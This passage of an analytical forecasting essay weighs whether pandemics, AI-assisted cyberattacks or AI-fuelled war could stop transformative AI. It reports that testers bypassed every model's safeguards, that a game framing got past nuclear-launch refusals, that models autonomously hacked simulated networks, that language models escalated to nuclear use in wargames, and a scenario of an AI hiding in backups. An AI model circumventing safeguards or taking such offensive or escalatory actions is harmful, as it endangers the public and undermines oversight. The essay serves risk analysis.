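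That estimate assumes the safeguards work. The UK AI Security Institute has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested, using methods that work across many kinds of harmful request. Getting around them is becoming harder, at least for the best-protected models. An expert needed 10 minutes to obtain forbidden biological answers from one leading system, and more than seven hours with another released six months later.

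Models that anyone can download are a bigger problem because users can cheaply remove the refusals and the developer cannot recall the model. The institute's 2025 report put these models four to eight months behind the best private ones, so a private model's safeguards may only delay access to its abilities. The delay is still useful if governments use it to prepare.

Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. The developers of Evo 2, a model that generates DNA, left out viruses that infect humans. Chan and colleagues report that other researchers then recovered a modest ability to analyse these viruses by training the model further on them. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute similarly found that filtering worked for downloadable protein models but might not survive further training.

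A design on a computer is harmless until somebody makes the physical molecule, so controls on making DNA apply whichever AI a person used. Chan and colleagues therefore regard the firms that make DNA as a natural checkpoint. But many screening systems look for similarity to known threats, and AI can design molecules that do the same job with a different sequence, so screening will have to improve along with the design tools.

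Anthropic concludes from its cases that filters alone cannot prevent misuse, because they cannot reliably tell a vaccine researcher from a weapons researcher. It wants to offer the most powerful biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked. This would not stop an insider with good credentials, so defences that work after a pathogen is released matter too. Guerra (2026) argues in *Newly created viruses are a warning* for building several layers of these defences now. A country that can quickly contain outbreaks loses fewer people, and attackers may see less point in targeting it.

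### From an epidemic to the end of AI development

Both panels gave forecasts for outbreaks that kill 100,000 people. COVID-19 killed at least 7 million and did not stop AI development. OpenAI released GPT-3 a few months after the pandemic began and ChatGPT in November 2022, before the World Health Organization declared the emergency over. Programmers could work from home, and the chip factories stayed open for most of the pandemic.

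| Pandemic | Deaths | Share of the world's population |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest that the forecasts count | 100,000 | 0.001% |
| COVID-19 | At least 7 million | About 0.1% |
| Influenza of 1918 | Perhaps 50 million | Nearly 3% |
| One that killed a tenth of people today | About 800 million | 10% |
| One that left 400 million survivors | About 7.8 billion | 95% |

The 1918 influenza killed a larger share of humanity than COVID-19 did, but it caused no lasting halt in technology. A disease that infected 60% of people and killed half of those infected would leave more than 5.5 billion survivors, including most of the world's engineers. The supply chains for advanced chips would probably break down, and governments might collapse, but the survivors would still have books, machines and a strong reason to rebuild. Such a pandemic seems more likely to set technology back by decades than to stop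 it permanently.

Killing 95% of people through disease alone would be far harder. The disease would have to infect at least 95% of humanity and kill at least 95% of those it infected, while people hid from one another and remote places closed their borders. Hunger and the loss of electricity and medicine would add to the deaths, so the disease itself could be somewhat less deadly, though nobody knows by how much. A smaller pandemic could still lead to a permanent ban on AI, but that depends more on politics than on the number of deaths.

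Hardly any of the evidence covers disasters this large. The Active Site trial measured whether novices could make a harmless virus, and the computer-based studies measured answers to questions. Neither measured how much AI would help a skilled team make a disease far deadlier than any in history. One of the few candidates for such a disease is mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. Nobody has built one, but Chan and colleagues discuss mirror life because scientists fear that immune systems might not detect it.

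A forecaster who used 0.3% or 1.5% as the yearly risk of a catastrophe that stops AI development would therefore be counting mainly epidemics that the AI industry would survive. The forecaster needs to know what share of all the epidemics counted would be severe enough to end AI development, and these studies give no basis for choosing between one in a hundred, one in a million and zero.

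## AI-assisted cyberattacks on infrastructure

Someone who wants to break into a power company can do nearly all of the work at a computer. AI could therefore help them much more than it could help a novice start a pandemic, because that requires laboratory work, which AI has so far done little to make easier. But the damage from a cyberattack is usually easier to undo than a pandemic that has already infected a million people, because engineers can restore software from backups and restart a power station.

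### How well AI could attack by late 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model has to break into from start to finish. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), those two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model a few months older, failed every time.

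Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful attack took 15.4 hours and cost only $168. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. Going from no successes to no failures within a few months looks more like a jump in the hazard than a smooth rise.

It is less clear how the models would do against a real organisation. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* notes that Zero Energy had no security team, was smaller than most company networks, and because of a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. It also imitated the office network of a research firm rather than the machinery of a power plant. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cybersecurity agency, thinks the latest models could possibly break into some British company networks, but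 would probably leave signs that defenders could detect.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber ability, the first of the company's models to reach that level. The rating means the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The security firm Irregular also tested the model and reached a more cautious conclusion in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model consistently found and exploited serious flaws, but it did not succeed against fully hardened targets. It was also barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection (52% against 51%), which matters because real networks, unlike Zero Energy, often have someone watching.

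There is less evidence on industrial machinery. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes tests in which Frenos, a cybersecurity company, asked ten unnamed models to plan attacks on industrial systems. Three models produced complete plans in about 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos considered frontier models did so in only 18% to 32%, so general ability did not predict success very well. The tests covered only planning, and a plan can fail on real equipment.

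The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) switched off the models' safeguards for its tests, so the public would find the same models less useful for cyberattacks. That protection may not last long. GLM-5.2, the best downloadable model AISI tested in mid-2026, was four to seven months behind the best private models on cyber tasks, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects downloadable models to roughly match the Astra models during 2027. Progress has also been faster than AISI expected. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Two models released after that exceeded both trends.

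### What attackers have done with it

In November 2026 Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026). Four succeeded. Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, a category that includes electricity, water and telecommunications. Two of these three breached their targets, but neither caused a major disruption. Italy's incident response team saw agents break into a large number of systems within a few hours.

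The NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency added that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses with tools already available to a typical attacker. AI made the attacks faster and cheaper. So far, AI has mostly helped attackers make more attempts, and we don't know how much the total has grown, because some attackers may be using AI for attacks they would have made anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that better detection could explain part of any rise.

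The most serious recent attempt on a power grid does not seem to have needed AI. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that the UK and the EU blamed Russia's security service for a failed attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025. The NCSC said the attack could have cut power to 500,000 people. The agency now thinks attackers are highly likely to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028.

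### Whether the damage lasts

To prevent transformative AI from being built, a cyberattack would have to cut off something society depends on, such as electricity. The failure would then have to spread to other systems faster than people could contain it, and either kill a very large number of people or last so long that society lost the ability to make advanced chips. Past outages provide some evidence about each step.

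| Event | What stopped | How long | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on Ukraine's grid, 2015 | Power to about 225,000 customers | 1 to 6 hours | About 0.015% of a day's national electricity use |
| Ransomware at Colonial Pipeline, US, 2021 | A pipeline carrying nearly half of the East Coast's fuel | About 5 days | Ransom of about $4.4 million, plus fuel shortages |
| Cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover, UK, 2025 | Car production | About 5 weeks | About £196 million in direct costs |
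| Blackout in Spain and Portugal, 2025 (accident) | Power to almost all of the mainland | Less than a day | About €1.6 billion in Spain |

In Ukraine, workers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand, although the control centres took months to return to normal. A more automated grid might take longer to restart, because fewer of its parts can be operated by hand. The blackout in Spain and Portugal was hundreds of times larger than Ukraine's and began with a technical failure that spread across both countries within seconds. Engineers still restored nearly all the power by the next morning, because the power stations and cables were mostly undamaged.

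Payments and communications can fail more widely than electricity, because the same software runs everywhere. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, which grounded flights and disrupted banks and hospitals. Technicians had to repair many computers one at a time, but nearly all were working again within about ten days. Malware could also wipe data, and recovery would then depend on whether companies had backups the attackers could not reach.

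Power, transport, finance and health care depend on one another, so a failure in one can spread to the others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against assuming that it will. Spare equipment, alternative suppliers and emergency services normally contain local failures, so a global catastrophe would require a disturbance that also weakens these safeguards. For example, attackers could disable a region's power and, at the same time, the phone networks that crews use while restoring it.

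Cyberattacks can destroy machines as well as data, and the damage to equipment would last longest. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, broke about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. Large transformers would be much harder to replace, because each is built to order and can take two to four years to arrive. In POWER Magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026), a contributor from Siemens Energy, which sells equipment to utilities, argues that AI can exploit a flaw in 15 minutes while utilities need months to recover.

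The best evidence about very long blackouts comes from Hurricane Maria, which destroyed most of Puerto Rico's power lines in 2017. The last customers waited about 11 months for electricity. A study for the island's government estimated that almost 3,000 more people than normal died in the months after the hurricane, or about 0.1% of the population. COVID-19 killed roughly the same share of the world's population. A global attack could kill a larger share, because Puerto Rico got fuel, food, generators and repair crews from the mainland, and nobody could send them if every rich country lost power at once.

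Even so, recovery is possible after widespread destruction. By 2024 Ukraine had lost more than half of its prewar generating capacity to Russian strikes and occupation. People endured long power cuts, but engineers kept the grid running. To stop transformative AI from being built, a cyberattack would have to do much more lasting damage than years of missile strikes, and do it in most of the countries that could rebuild a chip industry.

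### Attacks on chips and data centres

An attacker could slow AI development without hurting many people, because advanced chips come from a few factories that depend on specialised suppliers, and data centres need steady power and cooling. Several incidents show how easily the factories can be disrupted.

In August 2018 a virus spread through machines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, after staff installed new equipment without checking its software properly. Production took about three days to recover, and the company expected to lose about 3% of that quarter's revenue. Suppliers are another weak point. In 2023 ransomware at MKS Instruments, which makes parts for chipmaking machines, reduced one customer's quarterly sales by about $250 million. An ordinary power cut can do more damage than either. During a winter storm in February 2021, the local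 utility cut power to Samsung's chip factory in Texas, and production took more than a month to return to normal.

A coordinated attack could be much worse than any of these. Malware that damaged the most advanced chipmaking machines might stop advanced chip production for a year or two, because only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes them. But the engineers would still be alive, other companies would hold copies of many of the designs, and governments would spend heavily to restart production. Data centres are easier to replace than chip factories, and developers can keep copies of their models in several places.

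These attacks are therefore much more likely to delay AI than to stop it forever. At the invented hazard rate of 5% a year used earlier, a two-year halt would lower the chance that transformative AI arrives within twenty years from 63% to 59%.

A setback, like a deliberate pause, also leaves more time for another catastrophe to stop transformative AI from being built. In the worked example, a two-year halt midway to the threshold raises the chance of such a catastrophe from 6.1% to 7.0%. The increase would be smaller if the attack also shut down the data centres running existing models, but downloadable models would remain available.

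### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

AI models that find software flaws can help both attackers and defenders. The best evidence that defenders can benefit comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave large American companies access to Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, before others had comparable tools. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares these companies with Chinese technology firms, which could not use the model. The companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and took no longer to fix them. Outside researchers who had been working only on those companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code, so some of the benefit spread to other companies.

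Mosk found no sign that the extra disclosures told attackers where to look. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the companies' disclosed flaws within a month. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. The share fell because the companies disclosed many more flaws, and some of the new ones might never have interested an attacker. The study is good evidence that finding more flaws did not help attackers, but weaker evidence that it stopped attacks. It also tracks flaws only until a company publishes a fix, so it does not show whether customers installed it.

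Attackers probably have the advantage at the stage where defenders must install fixes. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) describes an argument by Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, which starts from a saying in computer security that attackers have technical problems and defenders have political ones. AI is good at technical problems, but it cannot easily persuade a hospital to switch off a system for repairs, or a water company to replace equipment that still works. Unlike attackers, defenders also need their tools to be reliable, because their mistakes can do serious harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the lack of standard ways to check AI tools makes them hard to adopt where reliability is essential.

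Defenders also differ greatly in what they can afford. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) discusses research on "trailing-edge" organisations, which have old systems and little money, and which face stronger attackers but cannot adopt AI defences. Many local utilities fit this description. AI could therefore leave a small water company less safe even as it makes new phones safer.

Direct contests between AI agents have been closer. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites 23 contests in which agents defended some systems and attacked others. The defenders fixed 54.3% of the flaws, while the attackers got into 28.3% of the systems. When a successful defence also had to keep the system running and prevent every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant, though 23 contests are too few to show that the sides were equal. The agents could install fixes without asking a manager for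 permission.

By September 2026 software makers had issued fixes at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. In early November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most servers, had received more than a thousand security fixes in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Horne still warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, and three weeks later the NCSC reported more AI-assisted attacks. The attacks may only have been delayed until cheap tools became available.

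Downloadable models lag behind private ones, which gives defenders some time. Giving defenders the best models first is a practical example of differential technological development. According to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026), the US Department of Energy has started using AI to find weaknesses in the grid and to model how critical systems depend on one another. But a utility with a small budget may take years to fix weaknesses that AI can find in an afternoon.

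### Whether a cyberattack could stop AI by itself

To keep society without power, attackers would have to break things faster than people repair them. Suppose each site fails again, on average, a time D after its last repair, and each repair takes a time R. In the long run, the share of sites out of action is

R / (D + R)

If a site fails one year after each repair and the repair takes a week, about 2% of sites are down at any time. If the repair takes two years because the attack destroyed large transformers, 67% are down. To cause a lasting collapse, attackers therefore need to repeatedly destroy equipment that is slow to replace. Defenders would also learn from each attack and disconnect equipment from the internet, which would lengthen the time between a repair and the next failure.

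A cyberattack can also disable the systems it needs to continue. A pandemic needs only people to spread, but malware needs working computers and networks, and an AI agent usually needs a data centre with electricity. The attacker therefore loses the means to continue as a blackout spreads, though malware planted in advance could still activate when engineers restarted a system. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) considers such a scenario, in which an AI embeds itself in backups and severely slows hospitals and ports. It rates the economic damage as comparable to that of a severe hurricane. Although this rating is a judgement by analogy, the damage would have to be thousands of times greater to stop AI development.

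*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that researchers have underestimated this danger. It quotes a definition of catastrophe that puts the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed about 230,000 people, at the lower end, so an attack could meet that definition without coming close to ending AI development.

The most skilled attackers are mostly governments, which usually want something from the world after the attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes a scenario in which a state prepares to black out a large part of the US grid, aiming to cause billions of dollars in losses without doing enough damage to guarantee retaliation. AI could eventually give similar abilities to a small group that wanted society to collapse and so had no reason to limit the damage. That group would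 still need a way to keep the power off after the first few weeks.

For these reasons, a cyberattack alone seems very unlikely to be a stopping catastrophe, even if AI makes attacks far more common. It could do more harm alongside another disaster, for example by disabling hospitals and vaccine factories during a pandemic. Even a few days of damage might also lead to war or turn the public against AI. A mistaken response is more likely when nobody knows who is responsible, and Swiss officials did not know who was behind the five attacks there. If an unidentified AI agent caused a blackout during a military crisis, the government under attack might blame the rival it already feared.

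## AI-fuelled war

A great-power war could harm AI development more directly than a pandemic, because bombs can destroy data centres and chip factories as well as kill the people who run them. AI progress could make such a war more likely in three ways. A government might attack because it fears that a rival's AI will soon be unbeatable. Commanders who rely on AI might make mistakes, perhaps with nuclear weapons. And most AI chips come from Taiwan, which China claims, so the stakes of a war there rise as AI becomes more valuable.

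### Fear of a rival's lead

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might fight to secure the advantages of advanced AI or to deny them to rivals. The advantage that worries people most is a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think a preventive war is especially plausible if the leading state cannot credibly promise not to use AI to dominate others.

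The risk that fear of a rival's AI leads to war depends on how close a decisive advantage seems, so it probably rises steeply as AI approaches the transformative threshold. It can also rise early if a government wrongly believes that a rival is close to that threshold.

History gives some reason to doubt that governments would act on this fear. The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 but did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from building its own. The United States considered striking China's nuclear programme in the 1960s, and the Soviet Union considered it in 1969, but neither attacked. Israel did bomb reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of those three countries had nuclear weapons. These precedents suggest that a country without nuclear weapons is in more danger of a preventive strike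 than the United States or China.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known plan for managing this fear is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief. They expect rivals to sabotage the project of any state that bids aggressively for sole control of superintelligence. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

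A state would begin its sabotage with spying and covert interference, then move to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down. Under the plan, states would also keep the standoff stable by discussing their limits, allowing inspections, and building data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. One limit Hendrycks has suggested is thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement.

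The critics mostly dispute three quantities. Suppose a leader thinks that being dominated by a rival would be as bad as a nuclear war. Let p be the chance that waiting ends in domination, q the fraction of that chance that an attack would remove, and c the chance that the attack leads to nuclear war. Attacking looks better than waiting if

p × q > c

If p is 20%, q is one half and c is 5%, the attack removes a 10% risk but creates a 5% risk, so the leader may order it. If sabotage would only delay the rival and q is one tenth, the attack removes only a 2% risk and still creates a 5% risk.

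*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, argues that p is low, partly because the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields, which would leave no single moment when one country could seize control. He adds that neither government currently seems to expect such a moment. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that a country whose AI could do all of its AI research might pull far ahead within months, so today's small gap is not reassuring.

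The value of q is also uncertain. Michael Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND had already argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. *Refining MAIM*, an essay by one author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that developers can restart a sabotaged training run from a saved copy. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground, and that a powerful state could block the supply of AI chips for months or years. What they describe would still only delay AI development.

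The ladder is meant to keep c low by starting with small attacks, but the critics worry that a government may not know when to start. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that spies mostly count chips and data centres, and can learn little about new algorithms that way. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had needed far less computing power. If each side knows the other might attack on weak evidence, each has a reason to attack first.

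Evidence that a rival is close to a breakthrough could often be wrong, as an invented example shows. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a rival is close, that spies would notice 90% of the time, and that they raise a false alarm in 5% of the other years. About 73% of all alarms would then be false, and there would be a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in a decade. If one false alarm in ten led to an attack, and one attack in ten led to a nuclear war, false alarms alone would create a yearly hazard of about 0.05%, half the 0.1% at which the worked example starts.

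Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information raises the odds of conflict, but they blame the AI race, which they say would be just as dangerous without MAIM. They also think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. This is a good reply to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, and it supports the view that the danger exists whichever policy governments choose.

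Other strategists would rather make attacks pointless. Mazarr proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while spreading out and protecting their own. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want the United States to focus on surviving disruption, whether or not it wins the race.

### What sabotage would do to AI development

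Perfectly effective sabotage could in principle stop transformative AI without a large war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a world where the threat of sabotage keeps AI at a low level, and suggests this may be the default outcome. But like a permanent ban, the threat would have to hold everywhere and forever. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe a standoff that postpones superintelligence until states can agree on something more stable.

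Past sabotage has usually only delayed projects. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos blew up the equipment that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research, and the plant was producing again within months. The MIRI essay describes tabletop exercises in which players representing the United States and China repeatedly sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed both sides, but its author had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI. The games are weak evidence because the players chose what sabotage could achieve, but they agree with the history.

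The first real attacks on large data centres came after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and they were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes the strikes as part of a campaign to cause economic pain. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) points out that the sites also served the American military.

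These attacks show that a country much weaker than the United States can put a data centre out of action for months, though none of them was meant to keep a rival from reaching superintelligence. The leading AI companies train most of their models elsewhere, and they released stronger ones throughout the year. If repairs take six months, an attacker could keep half of the world's data centres offline only by hitting each site again within six months of its repair, which would take a very long war.

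### AI in targeting

The same war is the best-documented case of AI-supported targeting. The US military used Maven, a Palantir system that combines intelligence from many sources and suggests targets. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an internal Pentagon review blamed old intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. The headline goes too far, since AI was one of several causes they named and the Pentagon has not published its review.

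Several facts about the strike are still disputed. Bloomberg counted at least 123 dead children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths in all and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The US military has not officially accepted responsibility, and President Trump at first blamed Iran. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) quotes retired general David Petraeus as believing that a human made the final decision. Both could be true, and a person who approves hundreds of suggestions a day may not examine any closely. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude played.

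It is also unclear whether the strike would have happened without AI. People make the same kind of mistake. In 1999 American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had used old maps to choose the target. The speed of targeting may matter more than the error rate. If analysts working by hand approve 50 targets a day and get 2% wrong, they make one mistake a day. If AI helps them approve 1,000 a day and halves the error rate, they make ten.

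A mistake like this could lead to a much larger war if it killed the citizens or soldiers of a nuclear power. The Belgrade bombing did that, and it led to angry protests and a diplomatic crisis but no fighting. Minab is therefore good evidence that commanders can rely too heavily on AI, but very weak evidence about whether that would lead to a world war. The military responded to Minab by expanding its use of AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). That might catch old data that tired analysts would miss, but it also puts more trust in the same technology.

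### AI and nuclear weapons

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe three ways AI could weaken it. Fast autonomous weapons could destroy command centres or the nuclear weapons themselves. AI could also analyse intelligence well enough to find hidden missiles and submarines, which would make a first strike more tempting. And military leaders could take bad advice from AI, or have too little time to question it.

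The second of these could happen even if the AI fails. If a government merely suspects that a rival can locate its submarines, it may prepare to launch at the first sign of an attack, and an ambiguous sign could then start a war. An AI model could create that suspicion long before it could do most people's jobs.

Trusting a warning system too much was dangerous before AI. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile launches. An AI system might have avoided that error, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that reliable AI advice could lower the risk of war. But the better a system's record, the harder it is for an officer to overrule it when it is wrong. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should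 keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, though the agreement does not cover the AI advice those humans receive.

### Wargames with language models

Some researchers have let language models play the leaders in simulated crises. In the most detailed study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led fictional nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation had a small chance of replacing a chosen action with a more aggressive one. This happened in 86% of the games.

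At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, and in 16 games at least one side threatened a strategic strike on the other's homeland or went further. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical use | Strategic threat | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
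| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Models reached full nuclear war three times (last column), but only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level and the accident rule raised it to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Nuclear threats rarely made the other side back down. The opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions.

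Deadlines made a large difference. In nine games with no explicit deadline, GPT-5.2 was the most restrained player and rarely used nuclear weapons. In the twelve games with a deadline, it used them every time it played. Payne warns that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effects. Still, testing the model only in relaxed conditions would have given a false picture of how it behaved under pressure.

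Payne also summarises two studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several older models tended to escalate in simpler conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. The second study is more informative than a simulation with only models because it compares them with people.

These games are weak evidence of what a real leader would do, because the models had nothing to lose and the rules declared a winner. Some scenarios also told the attacker that the opportunity might not come again, which is close to an instruction to attack. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models in different languages, using a game in which launching a nuclear weapon destroyed the opponent and won the game, and the opponent had no nuclear weapons to fire back. Several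 models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when researchers asked directly whether to launch, but all nine answered when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game.

The games can't give a hazard rate for nuclear war because they don't measure how often a president would ask a model for advice or follow it. They are more useful as a warning to anyone who plans to use models in a military staff. A model that refuses to answer a blunt question may still recommend a strike in a planning exercise, and its caution may disappear when the prompt includes a deadline, as real crises usually do.

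### What a nuclear war would leave

A conventional war could wreck many data centres and factories, but the evidence so far suggests this would only set back the development of transformative AI. Nuclear war is the most plausible way for fear or military mistakes to stop it altogether. Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Other modellers expect much less soot, and so fewer deaths.

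Even the higher estimate leaves about 3 billion people alive, as many as in 1960, shortly after engineers invented the microchip. But nearly all the cities that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines are in the northern countries that the war and famine would hit hardest. A pandemic that killed as many people would leave the factories standing. Recovery would probably take many decades, and it might fail if the survivors faced further wars or disease. Permanent loss still seems less likely than a very long setback, though nobody has good evidence about how the world economy would recover from a disaster this large.

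### Taiwan's chip factories

Even a conventional war could cut off the supply of AI chips. Taiwan makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, nearly all of them at TSMC. The Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated that in 2022 Taiwan had 69% of capacity for a broader category, chips made with processes below 10 nanometres, and South Korea had the rest. They forecast that by 2032 Taiwan's share would fall to 47% and the American share would rise from zero to 28%.

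TSMC has promised to invest $165 billion in Arizona. Its first factory there began large-scale production in late 2024, and the company plans to have a second running in 2027. TSMC expects the finished site to hold about 30% of the company's capacity for its most advanced chips. Samsung is building a factory in Texas, and Intel now makes advanced chips in Arizona. In October 2025 Nvidia showed the first wafer of its Blackwell AI chips made in Arizona. The chips still had to go to Taiwan for the final step, which joins processors to their memory, so the factory did not yet give the US a supply independent of Taiwan.

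China could stop Taiwan's chip production with a blockade, without landing troops. Taiwan imports almost all of its energy and keeps less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, which generates more than 40% of its electricity. A blockade could therefore shut the chip factories with little physical damage, and they could restart once it ended. An invasion might destroy the factories or drive away the engineers.

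AI could add to the existing risk of war over Taiwan. The United States limits China's access to the best AI chips, so a war that closed TSMC's factories in Taiwan would hurt American AI companies more than Chinese ones. That could make war more appealing to Chinese leaders if they came to believe they were losing the AI race. But a war would also badly damage China's economy, and the factories give the United States a reason to defend the island. TSMC's new factories in Arizona reduce the harm a war would do, but they may also weaken the American reason to defend Taiwan.

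The length of the setback depends heavily on how much chipmaking capacity exists outside Taiwan. Suppose a war ends all Taiwanese production, and production elsewhere doubles every two years as governments rush to replace it. If the rest of the world starts with 10% of the original supply, it needs about 6.6 years to recover. If it starts with 30%, it needs about 3.5 years. Existing chips would keep working in the meantime, so AI development would slow rather than halt.

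Even a halt would have a limited effect. At the invented hazard rate of 5% a year for transformative AI, a 6.6-year halt lowers the chance of arrival within twenty years from 63% to 49%, and a 3.5-year halt lowers it to 56%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 30% chance that war delays transformative AGI past 2042 includes setbacks like these. Such setbacks would barely change the chance that transformative AI never arrives, unless the war over Taiwan becomes a nuclear war between the United States and China.

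### Whether war would speed AI up

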